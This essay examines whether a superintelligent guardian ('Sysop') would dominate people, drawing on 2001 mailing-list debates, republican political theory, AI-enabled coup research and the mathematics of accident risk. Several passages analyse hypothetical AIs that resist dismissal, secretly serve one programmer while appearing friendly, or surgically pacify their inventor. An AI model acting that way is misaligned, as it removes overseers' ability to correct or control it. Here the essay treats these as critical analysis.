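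"AGI, Governments, and Free Societies", a 2025 paper by Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could push a country out of either side of the "narrow corridor" in which, according to the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, liberty exists. In this corridor, the state is strong enough to keep order and society is strong enough to restrain the state. A government could use AGI to watch everyone and to replace officials who might have refused an unjust order. If private groups gained the same abilities faster, the government could lose the power to enforce its laws, and people might stop seeing it as legitimate.

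A follower of Friedman would reply that private agencies can do the state's work when it fails. This works while no agency is much stronger than the rest, but unequal access to AI would threaten that balance. A more hopeful reply is that citizens, too, can use AI to examine public spending, organise campaigns and find out what officials are doing. Whether this keeps a country in the corridor depends on who controls the computers and whether the state can read what people ask the AI.

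Bullock and his co-authors recommend technical safeguards, rules that can change as the technology does, and institutions in which AI does much of the work under meaningful human oversight. This would preserve some of the human participation whose loss worries Kulveit and colleagues. But a government that waits for a person to review each important decision will act more slowly than a rival that doesn't, so it might keep human review only if the rival accepts the same delay.

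## Does a ruler that forbids only coercion take away anyone's freedom?

A guardian with no rivals would face no pressure to cut people out of decisions in order to keep up, but nobody could restrain it. Yudkowsky thought people would lose nothing by this, because the Sysop would block only violations of other people's rights. In March 2001 he challenged the other members of the extropians' mailing list to name something they would miss.

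### The standing challenge

The dispute grew out of a discussion about living in a simulation. Robert Bradbury, known for his designs for star-sized computers, asked how anyone could control what other people did with their computronium, matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible. Yudkowsky answered that people would own and control their computronium, but only through the Sysop's interface, which would reject any attempt to violate the rights of a citizen, by which he meant any conscious mind.

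In *Sysop vs. Liberty*, Gordon Worley (2001) objected that the Sysop had no right to tell him what to do with nanobots and computronium that belonged to him. He blamed most of the problems in history on people trying to control resources that belong to others. He thought anarchy gives the best results, and that the usual objection to it, that people are too stupid and slow, would not apply to superintelligences. He saw a choice between living free at the risk of destruction and living in a cage, safe from almost everything. He chose freedom, but thought either would be better than the present, which he compared to a cage with spikes pointing inwards.

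Yudkowsky posed what he called a Standing Challenge to such critics, asking them to "name one concrete thing" that they should be able to do and that a Sysop would forbid. Having full control of nanobots did not count, because critics had to say what they wanted the nanobots to do. "No decrement of freedom is involved," Yudkowsky added. Jeff Bone disagreed on SL4 that December, writing that there is always a trade-off between safety and liberty.

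The rule about nanobots is a fair answer to part of Worley's complaint. Every legal system limits what owners may do with their property, and a libertarian who opposes starting violence already accepts most of the Sysop's prohibitions. But Worley also objected to the Sysop having the final say over his property, however it used that power. The challenge excludes this objection because it accepts only concrete actions, and having the final say is not one.

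The challenge is also hard for critics to meet because it asks what people *should* be able to do. Yudkowsky can reply that nobody should be able to do the harmful acts they name, and that a Friendly AI would allow the harmless ones. A list member called Emlyn objected that nobody could answer the challenge, since nobody knew what the Sysop would forbid. Yudkowsky replied that what mattered was how far you expected the Sysop to make such decisions correctly. His claim that no freedom is lost is therefore a prediction about the Sysop's judgement, which no one could check in advance by reading a list of rules.

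### Minds made to order

In a message quoting Yudkowsky's challenge, Bradbury proposed manufacturing a conscious girlfriend who would take herself apart after 24 hours and have a built-in memory of consenting to this. Yudkowsky called it "probably child abuse". He imagined that somewhere on Earth there might be a woman who had come to believe, without coercion or false beliefs, that she wouldn't mind someone copying her, altering the copy, using it and erasing it, as long as this made somebody a little happy. He thought there would be nothing wrong with borrowing a copy of her, however horrifying it seemed to people today.

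Bradbury's girlfriend has a false memory, and the imagined woman has really consented. But a maker could avoid the false memory by designing a mind that knows all the facts and sincerely wants to live for one day and please its maker. Four days later Yudkowsky wrote that creating a mind gives you no right to command it, although creators do have some control over what they create. He also wrote that "consent – volition – is everything". If so, the Sysop has no reason to protect a mind that someone designed to be used. If the Sysop also considers how a mind came to want what it wants, it needs a theory of which origins are acceptable. Yudkowsky's condition that the woman's views result from "natural personality growth" points towards such a theory, but it is unclear what growth would be natural for a manufactured mind.

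Yudkowsky was much firmer about copies. Bradbury asked about robots that run altered simulations of themselves and keep whatever changes work. Yudkowsky replied that each simulation would be a citizen, and that the original couldn't inspect its mind without permission. Anyone who wanted to take the results back would have to decide that beforehand and still agree after waking up as the copy. Bradbury said he would then program only things that seemed conscious but weren't, and Yudkowsky approved.

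Another message from the same weeks, *Is Extropian-ism doomed?*, objected that evolution works by occasionally wiping the slate clean, which a Sysop that protects every self would never allow. Yudkowsky's advice to Bradbury, to reproduce if he wanted evolution and improve himself if he wanted improvement, also answers this objection. But under a Sysop no mind may erase another for the sake of progress, so progress might be slower.

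Justin Corwin wanted to settle a minor point in game theory by simulating minds of roughly human intelligence. Most of them would get hurt, and he would delete them all at the end. Yudkowsky asked whether Corwin would like to discover that he was a simulation in somebody's imagination and therefore had no rights. The Sysop would forbid the experiment, so Corwin would have to run it in less detail, so that no citizens formed. This is a concrete example of something the Sysop would forbid, and it fails the challenge only because the experiment has victims.

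Yudkowsky's message before Worley's objection contains a better candidate. He wrote that you could live in a simulation of the television series *Buffy the Vampire Slayer* and take on the heroine's personality and memories. But you would have to remember enough of the outside world to keep giving informed consent, because a Buffy who knew of no other life would not agree to be stuck in hers. You could forget completely only if the person you became would consent, and would be willing to take your real memories back afterwards. So somebody who wants to forget everything and become Buffy may not do so unless those conditions are met, even though the plan affects nobody else.

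Yudkowsky could reply that it does affect somebody else, the person who exists after the forgetting. This is a serious answer, since that person would suffer without knowing why. But a Sysop that protects you from your earlier self forbids more than coercion in the ordinary sense, and many people would consider that a loss of freedom.

### Open doors and doorkeepers

Yudkowsky was counting the acts open to people, but Worley cared about who had the power to forbid acts, so even a perfect answer to the challenge would not have addressed Worley's concern. Political philosophers draw a similar distinction between two ideas of freedom.

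In a 1958 lecture, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin described "negative" liberty as being able to act without obstruction by other people. This is freedom as non-interference. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) contrasts it with the older republican tradition, which is unrelated to the American party and which the philosopher Philip Pettit did much to revive. In this tradition, freedom is non-domination, which means that nobody has unchecked power to block your choices, whether or not they use it.

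The standard example is a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave spends each day as he pleases, so he seems free by the standard of non-interference. But his master could change his mind at any moment and would answer to nobody for it. A sensible slave will therefore watch his master's moods and avoid annoying him. Hamilton also mentions a spouse who heaps praise on a bad-tempered partner to keep the peace. In Pettit's image, freedom requires both open doors and the absence of a doorkeeper who could shut them with little or no consequence to himself.

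The Sysop does well by the standard of non-interference, though not quite as well as Yudkowsky claimed. Berlin counted obstruction as a loss of liberty even when it is justified, so Corwin loses a little when the Sysop stops his experiment. He gains far more, because the same rule stops everybody else from interfering with him. Yudkowsky's claim that there is no loss requires defining liberty so that it never included the freedom to violate rights. Many libertarians define it that way, but the claim would then be equally true of any ruler who enforced the same rights perfectly.

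By the standard of non-domination, the Sysop looks like the kind master on the largest possible scale. But Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue that freedom as non-interference already explains what is wrong with the slave's position. The slave can't, for example, insult his master and then spend the afternoon as he likes. The more likely his master is to interfere, the less free the slave is, and there is always some chance that a real master will interfere.

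Yudkowsky's position was close to this. In December 2001 he complained that people who spoke of an overlord granting favours were assuming that it might refuse. If the Sysop is certain to leave harmless acts alone, Carter and Kramer's view implies that people lose very little freedom. Pettit would still call them unfree, so the disagreement would remain even if everyone knew exactly what the Sysop would do.

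### Is the Sysop's power arbitrary?

Pettit counts power as domination only if it is arbitrary, so he thinks a good democratic state leaves people free even though it interferes with them constantly. In *Republicanism* (1997), power is arbitrary if nothing forces it to track the interests of the people it affects, as those people judge them. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), interference is arbitrary if the people affected do not control it. The two accounts give different answers when something other than the people forces a ruler to serve them, which is what Yudkowsky hoped to achieve by designing the Sysop's motives.

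#### Forced to track people's interests

The Sysop comes closer to passing the 1997 test than most benevolent rulers would, because it is meant to act on what people want rather than on its own opinion of what is good for them. But Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's theory to friendly superintelligence in general and concludes that only its own wishes would keep it friendly or, as he puts it, stop it from eating us. A government's power has to be "hostage to reason", which means that citizens who remain unconvinced can stop it and, as a last resort, overthrow it. A superintelligence might listen to everyone's arguments, but nobody could overthrow it.

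Yudkowsky had already given his best reply to this in 2001. He argued that people distrust minds because their ancestors met only human ones, which tend to interfere, and that the motives of a different kind of mind could be as solid a safeguard as a law of physics. He asked readers to imagine a world in which nobody can hurt you without your consent. This might be because a Sysop foresees the attack, because a friendly superintelligence long ago adjusted the laws of physics, or because the world runs on Worley's alternative, the "Unix" scenario, in which the controlling layer of reality is not a conscious process. Yudkowsky asked what difference the explanation would make, "except to human psychology".

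Sparrow partly agrees. He accepts that people would stay free if the AI's design made it incapable of wanting to act against their interests. But he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and he points out that a machine with a fixed idea of our interests might be unable to correct a mistaken one.

The comparison with physics also fits badly with what Yudkowsky said elsewhere in the dispute. Jim Fehlinger had pointed out that the Sysop would have to out-think every possible conspiracy among its clients. As the clients grew more intelligent, it would have to keep improving itself, perhaps forever, and it might eventually change in a way nobody had foreseen. Yudkowsky answered that a Friendly superintelligence would give up the role of Sysop if the arrangement failed.

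The Sysop's motives are supposed to be fixed, but its policies depend on what it believes, so it could decide overnight that some harmless hobby threatens others. A law of physics has no beliefs to change. The Sysop is therefore more like an incorruptible judge whose rulings can't be appealed than like gravity. The Unix scenario is closer to gravity, but a mechanism that doesn't understand what it is doing would have trouble distinguishing a new kind of harm from a harmless novelty. Yudkowsky thought this scenario less plausible.

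His answer also does not address Fehlinger's worry that the Sysop might get "a little dotty". A mind whose judgement is failing may not notice, and in this scenario nobody else is in a position to tell it.

Hamilton reports an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that seems to help Yudkowsky. They hold that algorithms have no will and so can't dominate anyone, and that government by algorithm could reduce domination by removing officials' discretion. This might apply to the Unix scenario, but hardly to a superintelligence that weighs reasons and changes its plans. Sparks and Jayaram add the condition that an algorithm must not simply carry out the will of its creators, so the people who use it must answer to citizens.

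#### Under people's control

The Sysop fails the 2012 test more clearly, because nobody who lives under it can amend its rules, overrule it or dismiss it. It does nothing to a person without that person's consent, but people have this control over what happens to them only because the Sysop chooses to respect it. Pettit compares someone in this position to a horse whose rider lets it go where it likes.

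In *Sysops and enlightened despots*, Anders Sandberg (2001), a Swedish transhumanist, called the Sysop an old political idea in a science-fiction setting. He argued that enlightened despots fail because they need accurate information about everyone's preferences. An AI despot would have to handle about as much information as the whole of society, and grow whenever the rest of society became more complex. Civilisation would therefore have to either stop growing or spend most of its resources monitoring itself.

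Brian Atkins, of Yudkowsky's institute, replied that the Sysop would need to be only as intelligent as the most intelligent being in its territory. It could store what it learned about each new thing and send out copies of itself, so its cost to society would be more like that of electricity or government today. He compared the Sysop to the US Constitution, which prevents certain things without limiting what people build on it.

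His reply about cost is reasonable, but the comparison with a constitution misses what matters to Pettit. Americans have amended theirs 27 times, and it has force only because judges, officials and voters uphold it. But the Sysop could go on enforcing its rules even if everyone alive rejected them.

Its makers could try to give it a real constitution. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines a superintelligence with a narrow mandate, such as checking that states comply with treaties. Elected governments keep every other power, human institutions can suspend or replace the machine, and it needs regular reauthorisation. Rost also assumes that it sincerely tries to do its job. He finds that it still fails four of six tests that political theorists apply to authorities. He thinks better institutions could fix two of the failures, which concern limiting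 its mandate and coping if it breaks down, but that the other two, domination and whether citizens can understand the reasons for its decisions, would need new political theory.

His reason is that one check on a central bank can make up for another. If the bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its governor and eventually replace him. But each check depends on somebody being able to judge how well the bank is doing, and if nobody can judge how well the superintelligence is doing, all the checks fail at once.

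Rost's argument is strongest against checks that require people to follow the machine's reasoning. Dismissing the machine might require less understanding, since a population could decline to renew its mandate because they disliked the results. But the machine would have to accept the decision, and it could sway voters beforehand much better than any politician. Rost also considers only a single machine, though he allows that several superintelligences with different goals might check one another.

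### Could good domination be acceptable?

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us and asks whether this would be bad. He points out that Sparrow's argument applies equally to God. An all-powerful and perfectly good God could also interfere in our choices, and we could neither control nor overthrow him. Anyone who hopes that such a God exists must therefore think that some domination is acceptable.

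Luck then imagines that humanity becomes decadent and fearful and decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten it. A superintelligence that cannot act against our wishes would let this happen, while one that dominates us could prevent it. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better. He concludes that we should want as much freedom as we can have while still letting a good ruler step in for the right reasons. He also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some dominating power over their children, because removing it would deprive the children of care and intimacy that matter more.

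The alien example shows that freedom is not the only thing that matters, but Sparrow can accept that. Yudkowsky's Sysop would do exactly what Luck wants, since it would protect the aliens as citizens. The comparison with parents is less helpful, because children grow up, and until they do, their parents answer to courts and neighbours. Luck mentions the argument that humans, like children, are too immature to govern themselves, but he does not make it himself. He is also not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler. His argument defends the Sysop only for people who already have good reason to trust it, and those people would still be dominated, as Sparrow said.

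### Would a right to leave be enough?

In his 1998 principles, More accepted almost any community whose members were free to leave. The right to leave can reduce domination even when a ruler keeps all its other powers. An employee who can afford to resign has less need to please the boss, which is one reason some republicans support a universal basic income.

Corwin asked why he couldn't run away. Yudkowsky replied that the Sysop would control all the matter in the Solar System, including any starship. It would also control the ship's tools and whatever they built at Alpha Centauri. Corwin wouldn't notice this control until he tried to torture somebody. Yudkowsky thought that unmodified biological bodies could probably be left free of the Sysop, but a person would still need a ship to reach another star.

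Fehlinger's version was harder to dismiss. He asked whether you could take direct control of your own computronium, split off into a separate universe and leave the Sysop for good. He also asked whether a friend could come too, and whether all the Sysop's clients could unanimously decide to leave it. Yudkowsky allowed for a "lifeboat" free of the Sysop, but only if a catastrophe had already broken the arrangement. He quoted the question about a unanimous decision at the bottom of his reply but did not answer it.

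He refused exit in ordinary times because a sealed universe could become another hell polis, where nobody could rescue the minds its owner created. An unconditional right to leave therefore protects the person who leaves but not any minds they later create. Letting people leave only if they promise not to create minds would require someone to enforce the promise, so the Sysop would have to go with them.

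This is a good argument against letting someone leave alone with the power to make new people. It is much weaker against Fehlinger's last question. If everyone, including every created mind, wants the Sysop gone, it can claim to protect only people who do not exist yet. The right to dismiss it unanimously is also the least that popular control could mean, because a ruler that stays when every subject wants it gone is not under their control at all. A Sysop that runs on volition might well comply, but Yudkowsky never said so. In practice, people could almost never use this right, since among trillions of uploads somebody would always want the Sysop to stay.

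Nobody could rely on a right of exit that the Sysop was able to withdraw. Yudkowsky had made this point himself a year earlier, when a list member who signed as sayke wanted to escape to Alpha Centauri. Yudkowsky replied that you can't run away from a superintelligence, even to the Andromeda galaxy. He estimated that if a thousand people each tried to become a superintelligence and fought it out, any given person would have a 0.1% chance of winning. A trusted Sysop might have only a 30% chance of working, which was still three hundred times better.

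The comparison assumes that all thousand are equally strong, that there is exactly one winner, and that nobody can make peace, which Miller and Hanson would dispute. It also concerns survival rather than freedom. Yudkowsky thought complete personal control was an illusion, since nobody controls their own neurons and no tool works every time. He advised people to think of the Sysop as a powerful tool rather than a competing agent, though he called the distinction essentially subjective. When sayke suggested that he might like to be the guardian himself, Yudkowsky replied that he didn't trust sayke because sayke was an agent and not a tool, an objection Worley could also have made to the Sysop.

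By December 2001 Yudkowsky had given up trying to explain the Sysop scenario, blaming an instinct that makes people see any powerful mind as a tribal chief. He told the list to consider the Sysop "junked", though he still regarded it as one outcome a Friendly AI might choose. Worley's wish to have the final say over his own property doesn't depend on seeing the Sysop as a chief, and neither does Fehlinger's question about who could correct a failing guardian, though some critics probably did imagine a chief who plays favourites.

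### Who would a guardian obey?

The 2001 dispute was about a machine that took orders from nobody, but recent writers are at least as worried about one that obeys a few people perfectly.

Liberal democracy depends on a rough balance of force, in which enough soldiers and officials can refuse to serve a would-be dictator. Suppose a government project builds the first superintelligence, which does whatever the project's director asks, and the director refuses to hand it over. The legislature could pass a law and the president could send the army, but neither would work if the AI could defeat the army. The constitution would survive only if the director chose to respect it. Everyone would be in the position of the slave with the kind master, but with a human as master rather than an AI. Making the AI reliably obedient would not help, because the director's power comes from its obedience.

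This seems avoidable in two ways. If AI improves slowly and many people control it, the existing systems together might be able to resist each new one. This is the coalition of polises again, and its drawback is that dangerous abilities also spread. Alternatively, the superintelligence could defend democracy and refuse orders to overthrow it, even from its makers. But then its makers could not correct it if it misunderstood what democracy requires, and people would again depend on a guardian that nobody controls.

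Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, study how a small group might seize power with AI that is well short of a Sysop. It would only have to surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. According to the summary by their research organisation, Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, the likeliest plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and a coup could succeed even in an established democracy. It identifies three sources of danger:

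- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- Somebody could build secret loyalties into AI systems that other people then trust and use.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the most dangerous abilities.

Secret loyalties are a particular problem for the Sysop Scenario. Yudkowsky wanted the AI, not its programmers, to decide how the world should be run. But an AI that secretly served one programmer could behave like a Friendly AI until nobody could resist it, and the public would have no way to tell the two apart. If evolution left humans prone to abuse power, as he argued, that is a reason to worry about anyone who could give the AI orders.

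One reply is that a plotter who replaces an army with machines takes an enormous risk, because the machines might serve a rival or pursue goals of their own. This might deter a careful person, but ambitious people have often taken bad risks, and the public would suffer if the plot failed. Another reply is that other governments and companies would have AI too, and could resist. That is a good reason for hope only as long as the leading systems are closely matched and nobody acts in secret.

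Davidson and his co-authors propose safeguards that suit both replies. They want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several parties. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. These measures fit Pettit's idea of freedom well, because they aim to ensure nobody has unchecked power, however good their intentions. The measures would also be hard to combine with a Sysop, which could not allow an independent system strong enough to stop it.

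## How much danger would remain, and should people be free to take risks?

Even a guardian with no secret loyalties couldn't prevent every accident. On SL4 in December 2001, Jeff Bone and Brian Atkins argued about how much danger would remain and whether anyone should try to remove all of it. Bone remembered an actuary's calculation that if disease, old age and deliberate violence disappeared, accidents would still limit the average lifespan to about 600 years. He added that the death rate would approach 100% at about 1,200 years.

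Atkins thought that a superintelligence could predict earthquakes, if necessary by simulating the whole planet, and could probably prevent them. If it found a danger it couldn't remove, it would tell the people affected and let them decide what to do. Bone dropped the earthquake example but listed other dangers, including a nearby supernova, a cloud of dark matter, and a physics experiment that makes empty space collapse. He admitted that most of these were probably fantasy, but he was sure there were whole classes of danger that nobody had thought of. He therefore thought it hopeless to build a machine whose goal was to eliminate involuntary risk, though he didn't object to one that only reduced risk within limits.

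Atkins wrote that preventing 99.999% of bad events was a worthy goal, and that preventing even 10% would be worth doing, but he did not promise perfect safety. He also said that an AI that stayed Friendly would not choose to become something "not worth the risks". Bone fairly objected that this was true by definition and therefore uninformative, though he called the goal itself noble. They disagreed partly about numbers, which anyone can check, and partly about what people would have to give up for safety.

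### How long would people live?

The hazard rate is the chance that someone alive at the start of a year will die during it. If it never changes, the average remaining life is one divided by the hazard rate, as the economist Bryan Caplan explained in a comment on Econlib (2009). An average of 600 years therefore means a 1 in 600 chance of dying each year, and the chance of surviving for *t* years is (1 − 1/600)ᵗ. The chance of surviving 1,200 years is 13.5%, so Bone was wrong to treat that age as nearly a limit. Anyone who reached it would have the same 1 in 600 chance of dying in the next year, and about one person in a thousand would live past 4,100.

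| Share of accidental deaths prevented | Average life | Age that half the people reach | Chance of reaching 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 years | 416 years | 13.5% |
| 10% | 667 years | 462 years | 16.5% |
| 99% | 60,000 years | 42,000 years | 98% |
| 99.999% | 60 million years | 42 million years | 99.998% |

With 99.999% prevention, accidents would kill about 130 people a year in a population of eight billion, compared with 13 million a year at Bone's rate. With 10% prevention, Atkins's fallback, the average life would be only 67 years longer. So even though complete protection is impossible, how close it comes matters a great deal.

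Bone's starting figure also looks too pessimistic. Xu, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Mortality in the United States, 2024*, count 197,449 accidental deaths in 2024, or 53.3 per 100,000 people after adjusting for age. If that rate stayed constant and accidents were the only cause of death, people would live about 1,880 years on average, and 53% would reach 1,200. The result depends heavily on the year chosen. The 2023 rate of 62.3 gives only about 1,600 years. The provisional count for 2025 is lower than the 2024 count, at 184,265, though Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson (2026), in *Mortality in the United States*, expect late reports to raise it.

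An average over the whole population does not quite fit people who don't age. The National Safety Council's *Age and Cause* attributes 75,761 of the 2024 deaths to poisoning, largely with opioids, and 47,026 to falls, which become much more deadly from about the age of 67. People with permanently young bodies would avoid many of the falls. In a 2026 paper, Bostrom assumes an unageing life of 1,400 years, based on the death rates of healthy 20-year-olds. The biologist João Pedro de Magalhães thinks that people without ageing could live for 1,000 years and possibly as long as 20,000, according to Scientific American.

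Figures for teenagers show how much accidental death depends on behaviour. The National Center for Health Statistics' *Leading Mechanisms of Unintentional Injury Death Among Youth Ages 10–19 Years* (2026) gives annual accidental death rates of 3.8 per 100,000 at ages 10 to 14 and 18.9 at ages 15 to 19. If people died only in accidents, they would live about 26,000 years on average at the first rate and 5,300 at the second. The older group's rate is five times as high, although their bodies are hardly more fragile. The report links the rise to independence, since older teenagers drive, work and go out with friends. If that is right, a good part of the danger left in a world without ageing would come from things people want to do. A guardian could reduce that danger by making cars safer, which would not restrict anyone's freedom, or by limiting everyone's independence to that of a twelve-year-old.

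### Surviving for ever

Bone was right that death is certain in the long run if the hazard rate never falls. The chance of surviving for ever is the product of the chances of surviving each year:

(1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × (1 − *h*₃) × …

where *h*₁ is the hazard rate in the first year, and so on. As long as no single year is certain to be fatal, this product is above zero exactly when the yearly hazards add up to a finite number. Suppose the hazard starts at 1 in 600 and falls by 1% every year. The hazards then add up to one sixth, and a person has about an 85% chance of never dying.

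A slower fall isn't enough to prevent eventual death. If the hazard in year *t* is 1/(600*t*), so that it halves by the second year and falls to a third by the third, the sum of the yearly hazards grows without limit and everyone eventually dies. Yet a person would still have about a 96.5% chance of reaching a billion years. Eventual death can therefore be certain even at a level of safety that would satisfy anyone today, so Bone's point about perpetual existence matters less than it seems to.

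Bone himself wondered whether death would mean much to people who had backups. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) calculates how backups affect the chance of survival. If each copy of an upload has a 1 in 600 chance of being destroyed each year, independently of the others, the chance of losing every copy in a year is 1 in 360,000 with two copies and 1 in 216 million with three. This assumes that survivors replace any lost copy at the end of each year.

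With a fixed number of copies, the person still dies eventually. But Sandberg and Armstrong proved that the number needs to grow only with the logarithm of time. For example, someone who started with one copy and added another in year 100, year 10,000, year one million and so on would have about an 82% chance of surviving for ever. They would have only six copies after ten billion years. Most of their risk would fall in the first century, before they had a second copy.

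The argument depends mainly on the assumption that copies are lost independently of one another. Sandberg and Armstrong expected the greatest danger to come from events that destroy every copy at once, such as a fault in the system that detects and replaces lost copies, the explosion of a star that all the copies orbit, or a terrorist attack on a large store of backups. If such an event has a one in a million chance of happening each year, average life can't exceed a million years however many copies there are. Very distant copies would survive most disasters, but Bone's collapse of the vacuum would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025), a survey of experts, records a disagreement about whether technology could ever cause this. Some argue that anything people could trigger would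 already have happened naturally, while others think that advanced enough technology can do whatever physics permits. The survey also suggests that some physicists may have given low estimates for fear of a public panic about their experiments.

In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel concludes that backups would make death a matter of degree. He imagines Shriya, a conscious AI who dies in a parachuting accident and is restored from a five-month-old backup. She has lost some memories and will have to retake her knitting course. If the backup were ten years old, the loss would be much worse, and if it dated from when she was five, the accident would be very like an ordinary death. If so, the hazard rate no longer measures everything people have to fear, because somebody could count as surviving for ever while repeatedly losing decades of their life.

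### Imposed, chosen and staged risk

Bone's claim that safety always reduces liberty is too strong, since preventing earthquakes would restrict nobody. He was writing three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and had seen security fears erode civil liberties. He expected a superhuman mind to take over regardless of what people did, and worried more that fear would hold back progress. Whether safety reduces liberty depends on who takes the risk and whether they agreed to it. A risk is *imposed* when somebody exposes other people to it without their consent. It is *chosen* when a person who understands it accepts it for themselves and could really lose something. It is *staged* when it feels dangerous but somebody has made sure that nothing irreplaceable is at stake.

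Few people want a right to impose risks on others. Schwitzgebel points out that a villain who secretly deleted Shriya's backup would wrong her even if she never needed it. But a guardian couldn't forbid every imposed risk, because ordinary life is full of small ones. It couldn't ignore them either, because they add up. If each of eight billion people imposed on you a one-in-a-trillion chance of death every year, you would have a 0.8% chance of dying each year and would live only another 125 years on average. Atkins's plan to tell people about the danger and let them choose won't work for risks like these. If everyone must agree, one anxious person can stop all the others from driving. Somebody has to limit the total risk and decide how much each person may impose, which is a political decision even if a machine makes it.

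A guardian that acts only on people's volition should let a climber go up a cliff without a rope, but a climber who slips may change their mind and shout for help. If the latest wish counts, the guardian catches them, and the climb was never really dangerous. To take a real risk, the climber would have to tell the guardian beforehand to ignore any later plea, and the guardian would have to obey that instruction even while the climber begged for help. Yudkowsky's rule for the person who wanted to forget everything and become Buffy instead required the later self's consent. If a guardian applied this rule consistently, people could take a mortal risk only if death would come too fast for them to change their minds.

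Some transhumanists worried that a world like this, with little real danger, would also have little meaning. Yudkowsky's *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002) is mainly about whether immortals would run out of new things to enjoy, but it also addresses the worry that they might need artificial danger to have any fun. Yudkowsky thought they would not, and he was content for emotions tied to personal risk to disappear along with the risks. He wrote that life does not become less meaningful "if you are never, ever afraid of snakes".

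He found love a harder problem. In a safe enough world, nobody could save a loved one's life, because the loved one would never be in danger. Many people today never rescue their spouse and don't seem to feel deprived, but in his imagined world people might also be unable to do anything for each other that they couldn't do for themselves. For altruism to survive, he argued, the loved one must badly want something and be unable to get it without help. He suggested contests in a shared game, such as helping a partner conquer a kingdom in *EverQuest*, an online game of the time.

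The suggestion only works if the partner cares enough to be unhappy about failing, so it requires deliberately keeping a little unhappiness in the world. Yudkowsky wasn't sure this was justified. Alternatively, people could adjust their emotions so that giving someone a great benefit feels as satisfying as saving them from disaster. He would not have minded if altruism became rare, provided everyone had the chance to act altruistically at least once.

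Simulations could supply the missing rescues. Yudkowsky's example is a person who plays Dana Scully in *The X-Files* and saves her partner Mulder, a puppet controlled by an AI. For the danger to feel real, she would have to forget that it is staged, and Yudkowsky doubted that she would still be consenting, for the same reasons as with Buffy. Or she could keep her memories and alter her emotions so that she is just as desperate to save Mulder while knowing he is a puppet, but he thought this was probably self-delusion. He preferred games with other real people.

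His doubt about consent seems right for a long simulation but exaggerated for a short one. Patients already agree to procedures under sedatives that leave them awake but unable to remember the experience, and most people think their earlier consent covers it. But a sedated patient can still object and the doctor can stop, whereas Scully can't withdraw because she doesn't know she is in a simulation. A guardian could partly make up for this by ending the simulation when distress reaches a level the person set beforehand. If the simulation lasts for years, the person inside it develops plans and attachments of her own, and an agreement she can't remember becomes a poor reason to keep her there.

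### Two stories about too much safety

The two standard fictional objections to a perfectly safe world come from the novelists Jack Williamson and Roger Williams. In Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), small black robots arrive in an American town with the directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They do all the work and stop people from doing anything that might injure them. They forbid suicide and give drugs or brain surgery to anyone who remains unhappy. Their inventor, Sledge, built them after his discoveries led to a terrible war, and he designed them so that nobody, including him, could interfere with them. When he tries to destroy their central brain, they operate on him and he becomes cheerful. The hero, Underhill, ends the story assuring the robots that he is perfectly happy so that they won't operate on him.

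The story fails as an objection to Yudkowsky's Sysop because the robots act to prevent harm, while the Sysop is supposed to respect consent and so would let Underhill drive. But the story shows very well that a rule against harm has no natural stopping point. Unhappiness and resentment of the robots both count as harms, so the robots end up removing people's capacity to object to the rule. A guardian that respects consent could slide in the same direction if it set a high enough standard for informed consent. It could decide that nobody who really understood death would climb without a rope, and therefore treat every climber as confused and in need of protection. Sledge's position also illustrates Fehlinger's worry about a guardian that nobody can correct, because making the machines tamper-proof made his mistake permanent.

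Williams wrote *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* in 1994 and put it online in 2002. A computer called Prime Intellect, bound by Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not harm a human or allow one to come to harm, learns to rewrite physical reality. It makes everyone immortal and grants almost any wish, but it won't let anyone die for good. Caroline, who was very old before the change and has been young for centuries since, passes the time by arranging gruesome deaths for herself, and Prime Intellect always restores her. She finds this world worthless. She eventually helps cause the machine's collapse, and she and its inventor wake up alone on an Earth without technology.

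The novel's society is closer to one under the Sysop, since its people may do what they like in worlds of their own. A guardian that respects volition could resolve part of Caroline's complaint simply by letting her die. But a right to die would not give her the life she misses, in which her actions have consequences she can't undo. Her deaths are staged risks, and the novel makes a strong case that staged risk can't replace real risk for somebody like her.

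The story makes a weaker case that people in general need danger. Before modern medicine, nearly half of all children died before adulthood, and nobody proposes to bring that back to give parents' lives more meaning. People who value danger usually value a kind they chose and have some skill at handling, and most climbers use ropes without feeling that their climbing is fake. The ending also undermines Caroline's argument, because she gains the freedom to risk her own life by ending the world everybody else was living in, without asking them.

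### When safety is the catastrophe

The largest imposed risks threaten everybody at once. In a 2002 paper, "Existential Risks", Bostrom classified the ways in which humanity could lose its future, and killing everyone was only one of them:

- **Bangs** are sudden disasters that cause extinction, such as a nuclear war or an engineered disease.
- **Crunches** leave humans alive but permanently unable to become posthuman, for instance because a misguided world government stops technological progress.
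- **Shrieks** produce a posthuman world that realises only a narrow and undesirable part of what was possible. A repressive world regime and a flawed superintelligence are two of his examples.
- **Whimpers** are slow losses, in which a posthuman civilisation evolves until little of what we value is left.

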